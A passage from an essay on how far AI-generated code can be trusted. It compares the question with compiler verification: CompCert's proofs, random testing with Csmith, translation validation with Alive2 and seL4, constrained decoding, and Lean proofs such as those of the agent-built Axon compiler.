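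Model companies also replace their products every few months, and experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. Compilers have a milder form of this problem, which is why aviation teams hesitate to update theirs. A team could likewise keep using one version of a model by running it on its own machines. The team would then know the model's error rate more precisely, but each program the model wrote would still be new.

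Bug reports also work less well for AI-written code. The argument over bug 323 lasted for years even though both sides could consult the C standard, and a prompt is rarely as exact. The Fortran user with the wrong results could look for the error in his 47 statements, because they determined what his program did. Someone whose AI-written program gives wrong results may find nothing wrong with the prompt, and then a person or another agent has to examine the program.

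The ability to work directly in the translator's output language carries over best to AI code generators. They usually write in ordinary programming languages, which people can read and change more easily than the assembly code that Fortran's users fell back on. This helps once somebody has noticed a fault. The industry could lose this advantage if Shavit is right that models will stop writing code for human readers.

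If a team applied the aviation rule to prompts, almost the whole program would count as additional code and need extra verification. The rule covers branches and side effects that are not apparent in the source, and most of the branches in an AI-written program are not apparent in the prompt. The password-reset request, for instance, includes no instructions for what happens when the mail server is down.

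A team could satisfy more of these conditions by following the example of Airbus's fixed patterns. It would restrict the model to combining components that people have already tested, and have ordinary software reject anything else. Experience with each component would then carry over from one program to the next, as it does with a compiler's rules. The team would still need a description as exact as Airbus's diagram to check that the model had combined the right components in the right order.

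## Proving the whole translator correct

Once a compiler's developers have proved a version of it correct, the proof applies to every output of that version, including the output for programs nobody has written yet. A record of use covers only the kinds of program that people have already compiled. Proof is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, and it also places the strictest requirements on the translator and its source language.

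### One expression on a simple machine

The method goes back to John McCarthy and James Painter's *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (1967). Hutton and Bahr call it the first paper on compiler verification in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (2017). Its source language has only constants, variables and sums, such as `x + (y + 2)`. The target machine has numbered memory cells and an accumulator, which holds the number being worked on. The machine has four instructions: `li` puts a constant into the accumulator, `load` copies a cell's value into the accumulator, `sto` copies the accumulator's value into a cell, and `add` adds a cell's value to the accumulator.

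The compiler has three rules. The number `t` marks the first free cell, and all the variables sit in cells below it.

```
compile(constant c, t) = li c
compile(variable v, t) = load v
compile(a + b, t)      = compile(a, t); sto t; compile(b, t+1); add t
```

For `x + (y + 2)`, with x = 5 and y = 1, the compiled program runs like this:

| Instruction | Accumulator | Cell t | Cell t+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
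| `load x` | 5 | | |
| `sto t` | 5 | 5 | |
| `load y` | 1 | 5 | |
| `sto t+1` | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| `li 2` | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| `add t+1` | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| `add t` | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The answer is right, but this run tests only one expression and one pair of values. McCarthy and Painter proved that, for every expression and all values, the compiled program leaves the value of the expression in the accumulator and never changes a cell below `t`. Their proof has one case for each rule. Constants and variables each need a single instruction, which is easy to check. For a sum, they assume that the compiler translates both halves correctly and show that it then translates the whole correctly. Every expression consists of constants and variables joined by plus signs, so these three cases cover them all.

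Suppose the third rule used cell `t` for both halves. The compiler would still translate `x + 3` and `(x + 3) + y` correctly, and a hurried tester might stop there. But in `x + (y + 2)`, y would overwrite the saved value of x, and the program would output 4. The proof would expose the mistake without any test, because the case for sums works only if the second half doesn't change cell `t`.

McCarthy and Painter assume that the plus sign means the same thing in the expression and on the machine, which avoids the overflow problem in `increment`. Their machine also has no jumps, so it can't run loops. A C compiler has to handle both overflow and loops.

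### CompCert's chain of languages

CompCert divides the translation from C to assembly into small steps, with eight intermediate languages along the way. This is the chain as of 2018:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| CompCert C to Clight | Moves assignments and other side effects out of expressions |
| Clight to C#minor | Simplifies loops and makes operations that depend on types explicit |
| C#minor to Cminor | Decides which variables need a place in memory |
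| Cminor to CminorSel | Selects operations that the processor offers |
| CminorSel to RTL | Turns each function into a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL to LTL | Assigns values to the processor's registers |
| LTL to Linear | Arranges the graph as a list |
| Linear to Mach | Lays out each function's temporary memory |
| Mach to Asm | Generates assembly instructions |

Each language has its own formal semantics, and each step has its own proof. If two steps each preserve a program's meaning, running one after the other does too, so the proofs combine into a proof of the whole chain. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes the compilation methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s. He uses so many languages because small differences between neighbouring languages make the proofs easier.

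The developers wrote the proofs in Coq, since renamed Rocq. It is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote the proved parts of the compiler in Coq's own programming language, so the proof applies directly to the code.

### The proof for register allocation

The step from RTL to LTL shows how such a proof works. RTL gives a program as many temporary values as it likes, while a processor has only a few registers. The compiler has to decide which values can share one. Take this function:

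```
a = n + 1
b = a * n
return b
```

A value is *live* if the program may still read it. After the first line, both n and a are live, so they need separate registers. After the second, only b is live, so b can take over the register that held n. If n starts as 4, the two versions of the program go through these states:

| Point in the program | Original values | Live | Register 1 | Register 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
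| Start | n = 4 | n | 4 | |
| After the first line | n = 4, a = 5 | n, a | 4 | 5 |
| After the second line | n = 4, a = 5, b = 20 | b | 20 | 5 |

The proof defines what it means for a state of the original program to match a state of the translated one. Both programs must be at the same point, with the same contents in memory, and every live value must be in its assigned register:

```
R(v) = R′(φ(v))   for every value v that is live at this point
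```

Here R gives the original values, R′ gives the contents of the registers, and φ(v) is the register the compiler chose for v. The developers then prove that whenever two states match and the original program takes a step, the translated program can take a step with the same visible effects, and the states will match again. Since the starting states match, the translated program can reproduce the original's visible effects for the whole run. This is called a *simulation* argument.

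Only variables that the program may still read need to match their registers. In the last row, n is still 4 in the original while register 1 holds 20, which is harmless because the program never reads n again. If the compiler had also put a in register 1, the match would fail after the first line, where n is live but register 1 would hold 5 instead of 4, and the function would return 25.

Choosing registers well is hard, and the code that does it is hard to prove correct. CompCert leaves the choice to unproved code and uses a small proved checker to test the result. If the checker finds that one value would overwrite another that is still needed, compilation stops.

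### What the theorem promises

The theorem about the whole compiler, as Leroy presented it in 2018, can be written like this:

```
for all S, C and b:
    if    Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  C ⇓ b
    then  there is a b′ such that  S ⇓ b′  and  b improves on b′
```

S is a source program, C is the compiled code, and `C ⇓ b` means that C can have behaviour b. A behaviour includes the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. One behaviour "improves on" another if the two are the same, or if it replaces an error with something better defined. In words, whenever CompCert produces code, that code can do only what the source program allows, except that it may avoid an error the source would have run into. For a source program that never goes wrong, this is the refinement relation.

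The guarantee applies only when the compiler produces code. CompCert may instead report an error, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, though it would be useless. Once a source program's execution reaches undefined behaviour, the theorem no longer guarantees what the compiled code does. The theorem's definition of behaviour also excludes running time, so the theorem doesn't cover the timing requirement for cryptographic code.

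### What the proof cost

The first version of CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and proof the rest. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and by 2018 his count had reached 100,000 lines and six person-years. About 15,000 of those lines were the compiler itself, and he considers them equivalent to some 60,000 lines of Java.

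Even steps that compiler textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct. The team made the task easier by writing a new compiler instead of trying to verify an existing one. On a small set of test programs, code from the first version ran moderately slower than code from GCC, by 7% at GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% at its second.

### What random testing found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, put the proof to an independent test. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs, on which they compared the results of several compilers. CompCert miscompiled this function:

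```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the answer should be 1. The code CompCert produced returned 0. This fault and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the source text and which the proof did not cover at the time. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to C's rules for converting between kinds of integer.

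Two more faults came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor allows only 16 bits for that number, so it can't be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof was correct for a slightly different machine from the real one. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

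Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no miscompilation in its proved middle part, where compilers do most of their optimising. Their test generator, Csmith, found faults in that part of every other compiler they tested. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so it left parts of C untested. The contrast is still strong evidence that the proof worked, because they used the same kind of test on all the compilers.

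### What remains in the trusted base

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that could still make CompCert generate wrong code, including in two extended versions of the compiler:

| Part that users must trust | What could go wrong | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Coq's proof checker | It accepts a false proof | About one critical bug a year in Coq, with no known effect on CompCert |
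| Conversion of the compiler from Coq into the language OCaml, and OCaml itself | The compiler that runs differs from the one in the proof | None known to cause a miscompilation |
| Formal semantics of C | It differs from the C standard | A few minor differences |
| Unproved parts of reading the source text | The proof starts from the wrong program | Two, both in rare cases |
| Expanding and printing the assembly code | The text differs from the proved instructions | Most of the faults |
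| Assembler and linker | They build the wrong executable file | Not counted |
| Model of the processor, and conventions for calling other code | The program misreads a value from code that another compiler produced | Several wrong entries |

None of the faults were in the proved parts. Most came from ordinary mistakes in the last step, where the compiler turns its internal instructions into text. In one case, it printed the numbers for a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs from the conversion to OCaml or from the assumptions (axioms) that connect the proofs to unproved code, though they remark that academics often try to eliminate both. They would instead prioritize a way to check CompCert's description of the assembly language and calling conventions against the real platform.

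Some of the wrong entries were harmless when the developers found them but could have caused harm later. CompCert's description of certain instructions omitted some of the registers that they overwrite, but the compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers. Someone could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, completed its proof, and released a compiler that generated wrong code.

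CompCert's trusted base has shrunk. According to the project's news page, the developers added a proved parser in 2014, a proved type checker in 2015 and proved handling of bit fields (numbers packed into part of a memory word) in 2021.

### Whether a language model could have such a proof

A proof of this kind needs a source language with semantics, a theorem that someone can state, and a translator whose steps can be reasoned about. Whether an AI code generator has the first two depends on its input:

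| What the proof needs | CompCert | Model with a request in English | Model translating a C program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source language with semantics | Yes | No | Yes |
| A theorem that someone can state | Yes | No | Yes |
| A translator whose steps support a proof | Yes | No | No |

The semantics took a lot of work even for C, where the team had a written standard to work from. Requests in English have no such standard. In an interview with ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, Sandrine Blazy describes defining a realistic semantics for C as a first challenge. The team also needed ways to validate the semantics, because it is part of the specification.

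Leroy reached a similar limit with CompCert's parser. He asks what it would mean to prove that a parser preserves the meaning of a program's text, when the text has no meaning apart from the tree that the parser builds. Programmers at least agree on what the tree should be for a C program, whereas two competent readers may interpret a request in English differently and both be right.

Without semantics for the source, `S ⇓ b′` has no meaning, so nobody can state the theorem. One alternative, used in proofs about individual AI-written programs, is to prove that the result meets a specification, without referring to the source. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) illustrates the difference with the specification "print a prime number". If the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiler has not preserved the program's behaviour, but the compiled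 program still meets the specification. A model could satisfy this weaker kind of requirement. However, somebody has to write a new specification for each application, and an exact specification is a different input from the English request.

Some tasks do come with an exact source. When Trail of Bits asked models to translate `increment` into Python, the input was a C function, and a preservation theorem for such translations is easy to state. It is hard to prove for a network. The network's calculations are as exact as those of McCarthy and Painter's machine, but their proof has a separate case for each of the compiler's rules, and a network has no separate rule for sums. It puts every prompt through the same series of multiplications and additions, and what it does with a plus sign depends on billions of learned numbers. Nobody knows a relation, like the one for live values, connecting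 each of those calculations to the meaning of the program.

A simpler obstacle is that the theorem would be false. It begins with "for all", so one wrong translation refutes it, and current models do make mistakes even when the input is precise. Better tools might reduce six person-years of proof to a few days, but no tool can prove a false statement. CompCert can stop with an error when it reaches a case it can't handle, while a model usually produces a program anyway. A future model might make no mistakes, which would make the theorem true, but its users would still know this only from experience, the kind of evidence Fortran's users had.

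### Guarantees from filtering the model's output

Engineers can still prove things about software that controls what the model writes. In *constrained decoding*, a filter examines the possible next tokens at each step and removes those after which no valid program could follow. The model chooses among the rest:

```
allow token c after text w   if and only if
some continuation e makes  w + c + e  a valid program
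```

The guarantee depends on the filter alone, so the network can remain as mysterious as before.

"Valid" may simply mean that the program has correct syntax, but a filter can demand more. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforces types, the rules that stop a program from, say, using a piece of text as a number. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, enforce three safety properties in C: the program never reads or writes through a null pointer, divides by zero or uses a variable before giving it a value. They checked the core of their theory in Rocq. Their filter would block this line if nothing earlier ruled out the two dangers:

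```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The memory request in the first half may fail and leave `x` null, and `num` may be zero. In one run, the model had written a line that stops the program if an array pointer is null, and the filter then allowed the array read. Without that line, the filter blocked the read.

Maghera and colleagues use an automatic solver to decide whether a safe continuation exists, but the solver sometimes fails to find an answer. The filter can then either reject the token, which keeps the guarantee but may block a good program, or let the model continue and check again later. The system does not model memory, and its guarantee does not cover errors such as using memory the program has already released.

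These properties are far weaker than CompCert's theorem. The version of `increment` that subtracts 1 would pass both filters, because it has the right types and breaks none of the three safety rules.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a guarantee of correct types may add. The researchers tested six older models on short programming problems in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. At the lowest temperature, and without a filter to prevent type and syntax errors, 98.1% of the programs from Qwen2.5-32B compiled, but only 82.3% passed their tests. About nine in ten of the failing programs therefore had no type or syntax errors.

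With the type filter, the share that passed fell to 72.3%. The filter did not support all of TypeScript, and it sometimes kept the model from writing a correct program. In one problem, which asks for a count of even and odd palindromes up to a limit, a model started to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. The filter blocked this, although TypeScript allows it. The model had already written "is", so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program had correct types but gave wrong answers. Other attempts ran out of time or space.

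A filter that accepts every valid program avoids this problem. Biagiola and colleagues built one for TOML, a simple language for configuration files, and it improved results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. But *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that such filters don't help a model choose among programs with correct types, and may make its choice worse.

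Filters can enforce stronger properties when the task is narrower. *ChopChop* (2025) can require the output to be equivalent to a given program, which is close to what CompCert proves. It met its constraints more often than models with no filter or with a filter for syntax only. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), Li, Rahili and Zhao at Netflix made a model write game rules in a typed version of the language Lua, using only prescribed functions. With careful design, they could extend the guarantee to errors that occur while the game is running. Like Airbus's fixed patterns, this method works because the permitted parts are few and well understood. The game's designer still has to check whether the model wrote the rule they asked for.

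## Checking each translation separately

*Translation validation* checks each translation separately, which is easier than proving that a translator is correct for every possible program. After each run of the translator, a separate program compares the output with the source and tries to prove that the output is faithful to it. Nobody has to trust the translator, so it can be secret, badly written or random.

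In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000), Necula credits the idea of checking each translation to Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, who in 1998 applied it to a compiler that translated the language Signal to C without optimising. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers*, a later paper that Pnueli co-wrote, explains that proving a full optimising compiler correct was not feasible because the compiler is too large, it keeps changing, and its owner may keep the code secret. The same obstacles apply to proving a commercial language model correct.

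### Finding the proof or receiving it

To compare two programs, a validator has to match their corresponding parts. Necula's validator did this without help from the compiler. It read GCC's internal form of a program before and after each stage of compilation and matched the two versions using clues such as the serial numbers of instructions. It then tried to solve the equations that would make them equivalent. Necula ran the validator while GCC compiled its own source code and the Linux kernel. The validator also exposed known bugs in an older version of GCC. Checking a stage took about four times as long as the stage itself. For some optimisations, the validator raised a false alarm in about one function in ten.

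*Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) instead makes the compiler justify its own translations. With each translation, the compiler issues a *certificate*, a proof that the output implements the source, which a simple checker verifies. If the compiler replaces `x + y` with 3, for example, the certificate has to show that x is always 1 and y always 2 at that point, and that the two programs therefore end with the same results. The checker doesn't have to infer why the compiler made the change. However, somebody has to write the code that produces certificates, whereas Necula could use GCC unmodified.

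Rinard also pointed out a gap in his rules. They compared only runs that finish, so any compiler output would pass as a translation of a program that never stops. He suggested proving the relation in both directions.

A faulty certificate does no harm because it fails the check. In *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, Rinard and Marinov concluded that a compiler could include components from strangers and discard any change whose proof failed. They considered established compilers already very reliable and mainly hoped to make new ones usable sooner. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) used certificates this way for optimisations that an AI agent had written.

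### Moving an assignment out of a loop

In the following program, `g` is a global variable, `a` is a global array, and the caller supplies `n`:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    t = g
    a[i] = t + i
    i = i + 1
return i
```

The loop reads `g` on every round although `g` never changes. An optimising compiler can move the assignment `t = g` in front of the loop. Primes mark the variables of the optimised program:

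```
i' = 0
t' = g'
while i' < n':
    a'[i'] = t' + i'
    i' = i' + 1
return i'
```

Both programs start with the same `n`, `g` and `a`. If `g` is 10 and `n` is 3, both fill the array with 10, 11 and 12. To prove that they always agree, a validator needs *invariants*, statements that are true every time the programs reach a certain point. Here the point is the top of the loop, just before the test:

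```
i' = i     n' = n     g' = g     a' = a     t' = g
```

The last equation means that the saved copy of `g` is still up to date. The original's `t` needs no equation, because the program always overwrites it before using it. A checker then tests four conditions:

| Condition | Why it holds here |
|---|---|
| Start: the equations hold when both programs first reach the loop | Both counters are 0, and `t'` has just received the value of `g` |
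| Branch: both programs go round again, or both leave | The counters and limits are equal |
| Round: if the equations hold before a round, they hold after it | Both programs write the same value to the same place and add 1 to the counter, and `g` has not changed |
| End: both programs return the same value and leave the same memory | This follows from the equations |

Together, the conditions cover any number of rounds, and the checker doesn't have to run the loop at all.

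The Round condition depends on `a[i]` and `g` being different places in memory. If `i` went past the end of the array, writing to `a[i]` might change `g`. Such a write is undefined behaviour in C, so compilers assume it doesn't happen, and the validator has to assume the same. Necula's example also relies on this assumption.

Now suppose that the programmer's loop also contains the line `g = a[i]`, just after the write to the array, and that the compiler moves `t = g` out anyway. If `g` starts at 10, the two programs do this:

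| Round | Original writes to the array | Original's `g` afterwards | Optimised program writes to the array | Optimised program's `g` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

A test with `n` equal to 1 or 2 would pass, whatever the starting value of `g`, but the checker rejects the change because the Round condition fails. For example, if the equations hold when `i` is 1 and `g` is 10, then after that round `g` is 11 but `t'` is still 10, so `t' = g` is false.

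Moving a division can break the Start condition instead. If the line in the loop were `t = g / d`, the original program would never divide when `n` is 0. The optimised program would divide before reaching the loop, and could crash if `d` were also 0.

### How Alive2 turns two functions into a query

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM, a compiler used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. LLVM does much of its optimising in its own intermediate language. Alive2 compares functions in that language before and after an optimisation, and needs neither certificates nor changes to LLVM.

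It relies on an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that there are none. Alive2 describes both functions as formulas and has the solver look for a counterexample:

```
find an input I and a result O such that
    the optimised function can produce O from I, and
    nothing the original function can do with I permits O
```

If no input values make the optimised function behave in a way the original doesn't allow, the optimised function refines the original. If the solver finds such values, developers can use them to reproduce the fault. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they check for refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways.

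For example, a compiler may replace the C expression `n + 1 > n` with 1, meaning "true". When a signed addition overflows, LLVM can treat the result as *poison*, which any value may replace. The query therefore needs to consider only the other cases:

```
find n such that
    n + 1 does not overflow, and
    (n + 1 > n) is not 1
```

No such `n` exists, so the replacement is correct. The solver proves this by reasoning about the bits, without trying all 4,294,967,296 values. With `-fwrapv`, the first condition disappears and the solver finds `n` = 2,147,483,647, because adding 1 now wraps around to the smallest `int`. For that value, the original returns 0 and the optimised version returns 1.

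In practice, Alive2 splits the query into several smaller ones. One tests whether the optimised function has undefined behaviour only where the original does. Others compare the returned values and the contents of memory.

To handle a loop, Alive2 copies its body a fixed number of times and leaves out any run that needs more rounds. It would miss the fault in the broken loop above if it followed only two rounds, but would find it with three. Some optimisations combine 32 rounds into one. For those, Lopes and colleagues recommend at least 64 copies, so that the check covers two rounds of the new loop. A pass from Alive2 is therefore a proof only for runs within the bound, while the invariants in the worked example cover every run.

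### What Alive2 found, and what it could not decide

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, which includes about 36,000 functions for testing optimisations. LLVM nearly always passes these tests, which compare its output with text written by a developer. Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from its own bugs or from tests that fail whenever an outside tool runs them. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and 28 had been fixed by the time the paper came out.

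One bug involved the sum of four 8-bit numbers, each between −128 and 127. The original code added them in order. LLVM changed it to add the first to the third and the second to the fourth, then add the two results. With the numbers 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0, all within range. In the new order, the first addition gives 200, which overflows. LLVM had kept a marker on the additions that makes the result poison if they overflow, so a sum that should have been 0 became poison. The fix was to remove the marker.

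Other faults came from the specification of LLVM's intermediate language, which is informal and written in English. For one instruction that chooses between two values, there were at least five possible rules for handling poison, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones, which had caused miscompilations. LLVM's developers had to agree on a rule before anyone could say which parts were wrong. The work on Alive2 led to eight changes to the specification.

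Alive2 gave far fewer answers on complete programs. Lopes and colleagues compiled five, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and checked about 24,000 pairs of functions that differed before and after optimisation:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used something Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

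Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. The most common unsupported features were function pointers (variables that determine which function to call) and certain library functions. Alive2 also could not handle exceptions or check optimisations that work across several functions.

Alive2's developers designed it to avoid false alarms, so it reports no error when it cannot decide. This helps people looking for compiler bugs, but a team that left code unread only when a checker had proved it correct would have to reject every undecided pair. In this experiment, such a team would have rejected 78% of the pairs, most of which were probably correct.

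Alive2 can also miss bugs. The researchers tested it on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported, and it caught 29. One of the missed bugs appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and Alive2 failed to catch five others because of a simplifying assumption about memory. The solver must also be trusted, and the team found six bugs in it that could make its answers wrong.

### The compiled binary of the seL4 kernel

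Alive2 does not check the final machine code. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein checked the translation of seL4, the core of an operating system, all the way from C to the finished binary. An earlier proof had shown that seL4's 9,500 lines of C meet its specification, but it assumed that the compiler would translate them correctly.

The team tried CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory because CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard. They instead used an ordinary copy of GCC and compared its machine code with the proof's exact definition of C. As long as the binary matches that definition, it doesn't matter whether GCC follows the C standard.

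Their tools convert both the C code and the machine code into graphs of simple steps. For the machine code, a decompiler proves that its description of each function agrees with a detailed model of the ARM processor. A search program then proposes which points in two loops correspond and which equations hold there, and a checker tests the proposal with two SMT solvers. The search tries many candidates, and a bad one only slows it down. For 33 of the 43 loops, the first candidate to survive a quick test led to a proof. The other ten took an average of 15 attempts.

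A compiler may replace a loop that always runs four times with four copies of its body. The checker first proves that a fifth iteration is impossible, then compares the two versions. Alive2 also checks only a limited number of iterations, but it doesn't prove that the loop can't run longer.

The results depended heavily on how much GCC optimised the code:

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
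|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 (90%) | 145 (64%) |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time spent on proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Most of the abandoned functions contained operations that control the hardware directly, which the earlier proof had also left out. At level 1, the check covered everything the earlier proof had covered. Most of the failures at level 2 involved changes to loops, including moves like the one in the worked example.

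The kernel is normally compiled at level 2, and level 1 made it 15–20% slower, depending on the operation. Like Airbus, the team had to give up speed to get output they could check. They also changed the C code slightly, for example by replacing some data types whose layout the tools could not handle.

Sewell and colleagues found no genuine compiler bugs but did find small mismatches between GCC and the proof's definition of C. Because their result depended on the solvers, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) began work on repeating the check in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, others later built similar tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

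### Why the translator may be random, and what the check costs

None of these checks depends on how the translator chose its output, and a wrong translation leads only to a rejection. Randomness can be useful, because a team can run the model again after a failure. If 30% of a model's attempts at a function passed, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In practice the model may repeat its mistakes, and a function with unsupported features would fail every time.

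The check requires a source program with defined semantics, and it may reject correct output because no tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) proved that, under mild conditions, every correct transformation has a certificate strong enough to prove it correct, but somebody still has to find it.

Rejecting a translation does little harm if there is something to fall back on. A compiler can keep the unoptimised code, and a team moving a program to another language can keep using the old version of a function. The checker tests only whether the translation is faithful, so it accepts any mistakes carried over from the source.

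### Where a language model has an exact source

When a model speeds up a function, rewrites its assembly code or ports it from C to Rust, it starts with a program that has semantics. A checker can then compare the original with the model's version, as it would compare a compiler's input and output.

Wei (2026), in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, trained language models to rewrite assembly code, using a reward that combined correctness and speed. The rewritten programs ran faster than those from leading compilers. But Wei acknowledges that such code "lacks correctness guarantees". Correctness was judged by tests, so the pass rates don't show how many of the programs a checker would have proved equivalent to the originals, or how many it would have rejected.

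The compiler results are a rough guide to how well a checker might do on a model's translations. The seL4 tools proved 90% of the function pairs at the lower optimisation level and 64% at the higher one, and Alive2 proved 22% in ordinary programs. The rates may be lower for a model, because a compiler works in small stages, which Alive2 can often check one at a time, while a model may rewrite a whole function at once. The rewritten function also lacks the serial numbers that helped Necula's validator match instructions.

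A team could ask the model to work in small steps or to supply the invariants. In another part of the thesis, Wei had models propose invariants to help a solver prove statements about single programs. The solver had to prove both that the invariant was true and that the statement followed from it. When a proposed invariant was wrong, the solver rejected it or ran out of time. The same method could work for translations, with the model supplying equations such as `t' = g` and a checker testing them. Asking the model whether two programs are equivalent would be a poor substitute for this check. Wei uses that task to show the limits of models' reasoning.

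For a port from C to Rust, existing compilers can translate both versions into LLVM's intermediate language. Alive2 includes a tool that compares any two files in that language, however they were produced. We would then also have to trust the parts of the compilers that translate C and Rust into it. A direct Rust version of `increment` should pass, because Rust either stops the program on overflow or wraps around, depending on the settings, and C permits both.

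However, good Rust code often organises its data differently from the original. A port might replace a chain of linked records with a single array, so the old and new functions no longer take the same inputs. The checker would have to reject even a correct port unless somebody specified how the two forms of data correspond. Testing alone avoids this problem, but it checks the port only on the inputs tried.

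When Troughton-Smith had an agent convert SameGame to Swift, the old code determined what the new program should do. A new feature described in prose, such as the password reset, has no earlier program, so translation validation has nothing to compare the new code with, even with a better model or a faster solver.

An agent may reorganise existing code before adding a feature, so many changes contain both kinds of work. A team can have the agent submit the reorganisation separately. If a checker proves that the reorganisation has not changed the program's behaviour, the reviewer only has to read the code for the new feature.

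## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written programs

A new feature has no earlier program to compare it with, but somebody can still write an exact specification for it. A model can then write the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If a proof assistant accepts the proof, a person has to read only the specification. Kleppmann argued that this arrangement could let programmers leave AI-written code unread.

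### What the person reads

Much of this work uses Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so one file can hold the program and its proof. For a sorting function, the file looks roughly like this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  ...      -- the program

theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    Ascending (sort xs) ∧ SameItems (sort xs) xs := by
  ...      -- the proof
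```

A person reads the theorem's statement and the definitions of `Ascending` and `SameItems`. The model fills the two gaps, and nobody has to read what it writes there. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks each step, accepts the proof only if it establishes the statement for every list.

The central objection is that a proof is only as good as its specification. If the author forgets `SameItems`, a program that always returns an empty list is correct, because an empty list has no items out of order. Some obvious repairs don't work either:

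| Specification | A program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is also as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in ascending order and contains the same values as the input | Sort, then drop repeated values | 1, 3 |
| It is in ascending order and contains each value as often as the input does | Sort | 1, 3, 3 |

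Lean would accept a valid proof for every program in the table. Even the last specification doesn't limit the running time, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found an ascending one. If the program sorts customer records by name, the specification also doesn't determine which of two customers called Smith comes first.

### The Axon compiler

Compilers suit this arrangement because the source program already determines what the output should do. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a compiler in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The agent wrote everything, including the definition of the source language, the model of the processor and the proofs. The language resembles Fortran, with numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, loops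 and conditions, but programmers can't define their own functions.

| Stage | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|
| The parser turns the source text into a tree | Rinard scanned the code |
| The compiler turns the tree into simple instructions | Proof |
| Optimisations rewrite those instructions | A certificate for each optimisation, which a proved checker tests |
| The compiler turns the instructions into ARM assembly | Proof |
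| The printer writes the assembly as text | Rinard scanned the code |

One group of theorems establishes refinement between the tree and the assembly instructions. Another theorem shows that a compiled program can only finish, stop because of a division by zero or an array error, or run forever. A third guarantees that the compiler produces output for every well-formed source program, which CompCert's theorem does not guarantee. If an optimisation fails its check, Axon discards it and continues with the previous code.

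The project contains 38,188 lines of Lean, of which 30,997 state and prove theorems. Rinard writes that the proofs removed any need to examine the verified code, and that he did not examine it. CompCert's first version was about as long and took people years of work, but it compiles C, a much more complex language. Rinard also notes that the model had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in its training data.

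He did look at the parts that no proof covers:

| Unverified part | Approximate lines |
|---|---|
| Semantics of the source language | 200 |
| Semantics of the assembly language | 500 |
| Parser | 650 |
| Printer | 580 |
| Total | 1,930 |

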